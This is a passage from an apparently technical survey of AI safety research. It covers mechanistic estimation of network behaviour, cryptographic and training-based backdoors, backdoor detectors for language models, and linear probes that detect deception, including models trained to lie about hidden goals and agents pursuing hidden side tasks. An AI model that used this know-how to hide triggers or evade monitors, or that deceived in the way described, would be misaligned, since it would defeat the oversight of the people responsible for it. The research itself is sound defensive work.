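For two ReLUs whose inputs have average 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, the first two terms are 0.025 and 0.0008, and their sum is within a millionth of the true value. The variance of a single ReLU's output is the case $i = j$, where the input covariance is 1, and the same two terms give 0.330 instead of 0.341. Widening the network shrinks the typical covariance between different neurons, but it doesn't shrink this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances, and the corresponding higher-order quantities, from separate expansions of the powers of the activation function. When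 they left out this correction and a related one, the method's error stopped falling as networks got wider.

After the last layer, the program reports the averages as its estimate. It has not run the network on a single input.

### Theorems and tests for random networks

A run of an MLP with $n$ neurons per layer takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, and sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method is faster by a factor of $n$:

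$$\text{sampling: } O\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } O\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The speed comes from how the error and running time depend on $K$, the highest order of cumulant the program tracks. The squared error falls as $1/n^K$. A cumulant of order $K$ has $n^K$ entries, and the basic method takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations, which is enough to match sampling. For $K \ge 3$, storing the largest table in factorised form saves a factor of $n$.

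The theorem applies to networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed depth as the width grows. This excludes the ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it. The target $\varepsilon^2$ must shrink at least as fast as $1/n^2$, but no faster than some power of $1/n$. Most importantly, the error is averaged over networks with independent random Gaussian weights.

The tests used ReLU networks and measured the true averages with 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and in some cases more, over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does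 less well in running time, because small operations that add little to the count take up most of the time.

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the method as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, a number at which sampling does worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate still had a relative error under 30% at about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to almost 1 in 57 million. This is the clearest evidence so far that deduction can detect rare events that sampling misses, though the event here was a large value in a random network, not a behaviour learned in training.

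### The 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited others to improve on these results. AIcrowd ran the contest with ARC. Each program received the weights of random ReLU networks and was scored on how well it estimated the average activations in the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, though the organisers expected the best possible algorithms not to use it.

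| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Depth is the main difficulty because each layer's description starts from the approximate description of the layer before, so errors accumulate. Sampling has no such errors because it runs the actual network. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation grows at most like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers. With third-order cumulants, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 512.

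AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of each network, and the leading entries mostly chose the inputs for these runs more cleverly than at random. The entry that skye_nygaard (2026) describes in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* used the same set of evenly spread inputs for every network. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the participants' write-ups with the help of a language model. The table compares public scores, where lower is better.

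| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Fixed, evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 |
| Fixed inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 |
| Mechanistic estimate only (Team Puffi) | 16.5 |

Team Puffi's better entry ran a mechanistic estimator through the first nine layers and used it to correct the sampled result, which reduced the error by about 18%. Most of the entry's accuracy came from running the network. The team's purely mechanistic entry scored 18 times worse, even though it cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%. The organisers had removed two entries whose scores were far better than any published technique could explain.

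There is still room for methods that use the network's weights. As jamesrahenry recounts, one participant proved that in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set of that many inputs, averaged with nonnegative weights, could do more than about 0.02% better than the evenly spread ones. Another participant took a method that ignores higher cumulants and gave it the true averages and covariances at every layer. This would have scored 0.55, better than any entry in the table. Much of the inaccuracy of mechanistic methods therefore comes from errors that earlier layers pass on.

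For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods, which returned the depth-to-width ratio to that of Wu and colleagues' four-layer tests. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026 and the winners were due on 15 November, but by early December the organisers had apparently not published a final ranking. The Phase 1 result shows that the known mechanistic methods lose to sampling on random networks of moderate depth, the setting that ARC chose because it should be easy. This doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since a better mechanistic method may exist.

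### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the much harder inductive step is to keep the estimate accurate as training adds structure. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) provides tiny trained networks to practise on. The ones that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of random numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. After each number $x_t$, the network updates its hidden neurons:

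$$h_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A\,h_{\text{old}} + b\,x_t)$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are weights that stay the same at every step.

The 10-parameter network has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients are constant within each of six sectors of the plane. In four sectors, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients differ by only about one part in 2,048, so the answer is right except where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are nearly equal. The errors therefore lie in thin wedges that contain about 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$ of all inputs, or 1 in 13,000. This agrees with the measured error rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find that rate.

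ARC also measures understanding by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how unlikely each fact in the explanation was beforehand and how much surprise remains once the explanation is given. An explanation is complete if the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For this network the total is about 40 bits, mostly for the signs of the weights and the two near-equalities. ARC considers that a plausible amount of selection for training and regards the network as fully understood.

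The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its sectors one by one would already be too much work to count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat many sectors together. Their estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

ARC only partly understood the 432-parameter network, which has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, and in two of them that maximum leaves out one earlier number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the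 time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and nobody has matched them to the hand-built design. ARC also did not account for the errors in its approximations. It could describe part of the mechanism but could not deduce the 95.3% accuracy.

A thousand runs of this network take about three million multiplications and give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate from the weights has to match that by deduction, which ARC would consider a major breakthrough.

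Some people have since described more of the neurons, mostly by recording activations. A mechanistic estimate would require deriving the same patterns from the weights. A commenter on Christiano's announcement in August 2026 claimed to have solved the network completely and to have computed an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly equal to the sampled value. The code is private, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim. The perfect agreement is a reason for doubt, because sampled values have some error, and making all six digits reliable would take more than 100 billion samples. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone that ARC had not reached.

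### A heuristic estimate for Max-of-K

For the Max-of-K transformers, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, while the true average is 99.92%. Proofs that avoid multiplying out the leftover matrices guarantee much less, because to stay valid they must allow for far more noise than there is.

A heuristic estimate would assume that the signs in the leftover matrices are unrelated, and so predict little noise without multiplying the matrices out. It would probably put the accuracy much closer to 99.92% than the proofs do. But if training had aligned the leftover terms so that they added up on certain inputs, the estimate would be too high until somebody supplied the missing structure as advice. The proved bound of 95.3% would still hold.

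### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (August 2026) announced a return to ARC as executive director and reduced its plan to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains a network could also explain it. Christiano puts the second bet at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and sees a good chance that, if the plan fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

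The 432-parameter network is evidence against the bet that explanations can be found, because it is easy to train but several researchers have failed to explain it. Christiano argues that mathematicians explain by hand what they discover by hand, so gradient descent should likewise be able to find explanations for what it discovers, once somebody knows how to set up the search. Nobody yet knows how to do that. The Alignment Research Center admits that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

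Another difficulty is that the theorems assume Gaussian inputs, but nobody can deduce the distribution of real inputs, such as how often people ask for homework help, from a model's weights. ARC would learn this distribution from samples and use deduction only for the model. It argues that this is safe because training may have optimised the model to deceive its overseers, but nothing has optimised the world to do so. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the details.

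One commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances, so no account of the model's computation can determine which differences matter. Christiano partly answers this in replies to other commenters. The estimator's output would never be that a model is "trying" to do something. But it could be the probability that an incident would look terrible under investigation, which should rise sharply when a model attempts a takeover. Christiano acknowledges that this fails if the takeover would also fool the investigators. The commenter is right that somebody must still choose what to estimate, and ARC calls this choice the most neglected part of its agenda. The related hope of detecting when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons has not yet been stated precisely.

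### From random weights to one trained model

Sampling has the advantage that its error bound holds for any fixed network, trained or not, as long as the samples are random draws from the right distribution. The theorem for cumulant propagation also averages over the weights. It implies, for example, that at most 1% of random networks have a squared error more than 100 times the average, but it doesn't identify those networks.

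Trained networks could all be among those on which the estimator fails. The neuron that recognises a 20-bit trigger, for example, has a positive weight for each 1 and a negative weight for each 0. Random weights have the right signs for a particular trigger in about one network in a million. If an estimator's squared error were 1 on every such network, its average squared error would rise by only about a millionth. Training selects far more than 20 signs, so a trained network can be far more unusual than this, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on their estimates, this worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly for this reason.

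For AlgZoo, ARC suggests adding noise to the trained weights and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies or, better, averaging over networks trained from different random seeds. The version of the matching sampling principle with an explaining algorithm also averages over seeds. A proof of it for a real training method would guarantee accurate estimates for typical networks trained that way, which is much closer to what a developer needs. A developer who deploys one model would still have to assume that its training run was typical.

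## Finding hidden backdoors

In the 20-bit example, anyone could read the trigger from the weights, but an attacker can use cryptography to hide one far better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. If they are, no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work on every network. Detectors for language models find many backdoors, but they rely on assumptions about how the backdoor works or how it got there.

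### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for deciding on loans. A dishonest company keeps a secret key, with which it can slightly alter any application and get the decision it wants. Let $h$ be a network from honest training and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ satisfies

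$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ sets the level of security and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. In other words, the bank can do almost no better than guess. There are two versions of the result, which differ in what the bank may examine.

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector gets | The network's answers to any inputs it chooses | All the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
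| Networks covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier features, and ReLU networks with one random hidden layer |
| What must be hard | Forging digital signatures | Continuous learning with errors (Fourier features) or sparse PCA (ReLU networks) |

In the black-box version, the bank cannot find even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help it make new ones either. The white-box version is much stronger but covers only simple designs, in which training leaves the hidden layer at its random starting values. It doesn't cover deep networks that adjust all their layers during training, such as language models.

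The theorem also limits robustness proofs. Suppose honest training produces a network with no adversarial examples. The backdoored copy has one near every input, so a sound verifier can never prove it robust to changes as large as those that trigger the backdoor. If an efficient verifier could often prove the honest network robust to such changes, it could be used to distinguish the two networks, which contradicts the theorem. An efficient and sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to prove such honest networks robust.

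### The assumptions in late 2026

The white-box result for Fourier features relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical. Other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. Continuous learning with errors is based on these lattices, so the assumption that it is hard to solve now has somewhat better support.

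Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a pattern in noisy data that involves only a few of the variables. The evidence that it is hard comes from the planted clique problem, in which somebody hides a group of $k$ mutually connected points in a random network of $n$ points. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm when $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, despite decades of effort. That work appeared a month before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation doesn't break the assumption, because OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT still takes far more than polynomial time. Computational Complexity gives its running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

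$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Still, decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence of hardness than they seemed a year earlier.

Digital signatures are also probably a safe assumption, though some schemes may not be secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't say which. Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the weakness concerns elliptic curves, and says secure hash functions are almost surely unaffected. Digital signatures can be built from secure hash functions alone, so the black-box theorem doesn't need elliptic curves.

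### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender may not need to judge a whole network in advance. It may be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$.
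2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function and can draw further inputs from $D$. The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker chooses $f$, because otherwise the attacker could make a clean function look like a backdoored one. For example, suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose $f$ to output 1 on the trigger and $f^*$ to output 1 on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function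 with one special input and an unrelated input to judge, and could only guess.

### The threshold for unlimited defenders

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of points to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The rules "yes if $x$ is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, they can't say yes to the smaller and no to the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best possible probability of winning is

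$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one over the VC dimension.

If a class of functions can label some set of $d$ points in every possible way, an attacker can use only those points as inputs and flip the function's answer on one of them. The backdoor then affects one input in $d$, and the altered function looks just as normal as the original. A backdoor that affects a much smaller fraction of inputs requires a function that is unusual for its class. The defender can detect it by collecting examples of the function's answers, learning a new function from them and checking whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. The examples are unlikely to include an altered answer, so the new function usually gives the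 original one. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote is more reliable. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof's bound gives the defender at least about a 99.8% chance of deciding correctly, using around 200,000 examples for each vote.

This would take an enormous amount of computing for a large neural network. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at least roughly its number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need many billions of examples per vote. The theorem's learning method also takes exponential time.

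### What efficient defenders can do

If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, it can replace the slow step in the voting method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The reverse is false, though Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is contrived.

They also give a more natural case in which defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs therefore go deeper than 20 steps. Suppose a backdoor may change the output on at most one input in $2^{50}$. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in each tree, so the two paths together must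 check at least 50 bits. The path in the original tree is almost always at most 20 steps long, so the path in the backdoored tree must then be at least 30. The defender can therefore check an input by running the given tree once and measuring how deep the input goes.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. Such defences are hard to extend to other functions. Thomas Read found a counterexample in which a logical formula has a backdoor on exactly one input, yet every gate receives each possible combination of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for unusual activity at individual gates would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active almost only on the trigger, but a defender has to know which rewriting to try.

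### Obfuscation as a limit

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and size the result came from. If such obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size circuits. Every polynomial-time detector does barely better than random guessing, even when the backdoor changes only one of $2^n$ inputs. A defender with unlimited computation would easily detect such a backdoor, since one in $2^n$ is far below the VC threshold. Neural networks can carry out the computations of these circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all networks.

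This is the assumption here most in doubt after the events of late 2026. The best evidence that obfuscation is possible is a construction that Jain, Lin and Sahai published in 2021. It uses pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, so the reported weakness might affect it. The laboratories have not published enough to determine whether it does. If the construction fails, obfuscation could still be possible by another method.

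The 2024 paper left open whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with their size, allow an efficient defence. These circuits are not efficiently learnable under standard assumptions, so an efficient defence would need to do more than relearn the function.

### Backdoors that come from training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs that it is in training. They think ordinary training, which doesn't use cryptography, is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction but could plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense. The defender also has an advantage in the game that is missing from the deceptive alignment case, because the game's trigger is random and nothing makes a deceptive model's trigger random. Learning a new function from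 the model's answers is not very reassuring either, since a similar learning process produced the deception.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that one common kind of attacker, who influences the network only through the labels of poisoned training examples, can't use cryptographic hiding. If the attack works, training has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training can't either, and the attack fails.

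To test this, Kaneko planted backdoors in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 triggers and a learnable rule, the attacked models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule that is hard to learn, both accuracies stayed at about 50%. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

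Somebody looking for an unknown backdoor has no labelled triggers, so Kaneko also tried a program that searches the attacked model for likely triggers and labels them by the model's own responses. This was enough to recover most rules that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but it usually failed with ten. The search was also given the malicious output, which an auditor often wouldn't have.

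### Watching the training

A defender who trains the network has much more information than one who receives only the finished weights. In the obfuscation construction, for example, anyone with the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. Obfuscation is partly why the Alignment Research Center wants to build up its estimator's advice during training. The Center also believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes to work against an adversary.

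But watching a training run isn't always enough. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors stay hidden even from someone who sees the training data and the random numbers, because the attacker's random numbers look like ordinary ones. The defender has to choose the random numbers or get proof that they were generated honestly. They suggest that a company could prove it ran the agreed training algorithm correctly, though producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to choose the algorithm, because that customer can't specify what an honest run would be.

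In deceptive alignment, no attacker picks the random numbers, so observing training may be more useful there. Christiano and colleagues think access to the whole training process might be enough to detect the trigger, but they don't prove this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. One way is to run the network on several copies of each input with random noise added and combine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can work if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker alters an input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger alteration, and too much noise makes the network useless on ordinary inputs. Training the network for a few more steps doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

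Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues took another approach in 2024, which Christiano and colleagues summarise. Their defender queries a suspicious model and computes its own answer, which is accurate on average whether or not the model has a backdoor. They proved that the method is efficient for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Language models have no comparable guarantee. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors from language models. Targeted latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its activations. In the models tested, it removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger.

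### Detectors for language models

Most detectors for language models have been tested on sleeper agents, models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger appears. The trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026), so filtering out strange strings is not enough. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes on a sleeper agent's activations could detect when it was about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, so a probe scored a random case of misbehaviour above a random harmless case more than 99% of the time. The probes did not need examples of the trigger, but they could raise an alarm only once the trigger had appeared.

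Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger before anyone uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them.

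*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) checks a model's answers instead of its internals. The detector measures how far their meaning departs from a safe baseline and tests the model on questions with known answers. On a model known to have a backdoor, it was 92.5% accurate with no false alarms. If half the test cases involved the backdoor, these figures imply that it missed 15% of them.

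The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to interpret. On a sleeper agent based on Llama-2-7B, which responds to a deployment tag, the top group contained phrases like "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to narrow the search. The method also found the general theme of another model's trigger, which was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*. Other researchers had planted both backdoors, so neither was designed to suit the detector.

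Each of these methods needs an assumption where a guarantee would need a proof.

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Learning and voting (Christiano and colleagues) | The trigger is random, and a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions |
| Recovering the rule (Kaneko) | The attacker used only labels, and the defender has representative examples of triggers |
| Adding noise to inputs (Goldwasser and colleagues) | The attacker's alterations stay below a known size |
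| Probes for sleeper agents | Misbehaviour produces a similar pattern of activations to the one the probe learned |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model contains enough information to reconstruct the trigger, and the malicious output is consistent enough to recognise |
| Semantic drift | Malicious answers differ noticeably from the safe baseline |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Prompts related to the trigger stand out, and a person will recognise what they have in common |

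The assumptions behind the theoretical methods are conditions in a theorem, so a defender who could show that they hold would have a guarantee. For the language-model detectors, the evidence is that the assumptions held often enough on deliberately planted backdoors. The tests didn't include backdoors that arose unintentionally in training, so a high detection rate on planted backdoors doesn't establish how often a detector would find unintended ones.

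## Detecting deception in language models with probes

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is honest, but a company running one can check its activations for signs of deception during use. The usual tool is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations at one point in the model. Unlike backdoor detectors, which look for a trigger or the behaviour it sets off, deception probes look for an internal difference between honest and dishonest statements. Testing can give a probe a statistical guarantee at best, and even that is hard to get for deception because few examples have reliable labels.

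### How a linear probe works

For each token, a layer of the model produces a list of activations $h$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of deception:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model's weights, until $p$ is high on deceptive examples and low on honest ones.

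Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the procedure in *Did you lie?*:

1. Pair statements of fact with an instruction to be honest, and pair the same statements with an instruction to deceive.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement and record the activations at one layer for the last five remaining tokens.
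3. Fit $w$ and $b$ to tell the two conditions apart.
4. Score a new response by averaging the probe's output over all its tokens.
5. Set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses exceed it.

The statements are the same in both conditions, so the probe can only learn from the differences the instruction causes inside the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe using activations from layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B and set the threshold with 1,000 ordinary responses.

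That layer has 8,192 activations per token, so the probe needs 8,192 multiplications while the model needs about 70 billion. This is why Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests running probes all the time and using slower monitors to examine whatever the probes flag.

### The 96% detection rate and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They tested it on fictional scenarios that encourage the model to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an insider tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information.

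Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an error in the released code. The code should have averaged the token scores within each ordinary response and set the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceeded. Instead, it pooled the token scores from all the ordinary responses and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the corrected threshold, the detection rate on the Roleplaying data set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe had not changed, so the original threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses as deceptive.

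The probe also does worse on other kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained with the original prompts performed poorly on varied data sets such as MASK, a collection of scenarios that pressure a model to lie. One reason is that probes pick up accidental features of their training data.

### Lies that come from training

In most tests, a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training would lie without one. To imitate such a model, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to keep secrets. One learned that its user is a woman. When it translates the user's sentences into French, it chooses feminine forms, but it denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning (chain of thought) mentions the secret, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

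The study compared the original probe with a new one, which reads the model's activations at its answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. A third detector uses no activations and classifies the model by how strongly it leans towards each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50. The table gives medians.

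| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe with a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The original probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its decisions were hardly better than guessing. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which was set on ordinary chat and didn't suit these conversations. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

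### The strongest results of 2026

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. Some of their probes are small transformers that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

The probes were tested on agents that carried out an ordinary task while also following instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each action, a program adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. It fills in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer and compares the probe's scores for the two. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on Qwen3.5-397B,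 the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong text monitor. On another large model, Kimi K3, simple linear probes reached 0.89, while larger probe designs reached 0.98.

These figures are impressive for a method that takes so little compute, but Hollinsworth and colleagues left monitors that read the agent's reasoning out of the comparison. They also set each threshold on the same test steps they used to measure detection, so the 1% false-alarm rate may not hold on new data.

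A harder test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Two models can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and one not, so a monitor with access only to the text cannot distinguish the two denials. The probes reached AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. The median for the transformer probe was 90.8%, but measuring how strongly the model favoured a confession over a denial gave 91.3%, so much of the signal on these models was available without a probe.

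The eighth model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, so an auditor who tested the model only with free customers would find almost no evidence of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free customers.

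### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a probe catches all 300 deceptive responses in a test. If its true miss rate were $m$, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-m)^{300}$$

A probe that misses 1% of deceptive responses has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 in a test. A tester who sees no misses in 300 can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but only for responses drawn from the same distribution as the test. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 deceptive responses without a miss.

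The responses also have to be independent, and the tester has to choose the threshold before testing. Test sets often contain fewer independent responses than their size suggests. The 700 runs behind the SHADE-Arena results use only 14 scenarios. If a probe either succeeded on every run of a scenario or failed on every run, succeeding on all 14 scenarios would show only that it fails on fewer than about 19% of similar scenarios.

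False alarms cause a separate problem when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive responses and raises false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Out of a million responses:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

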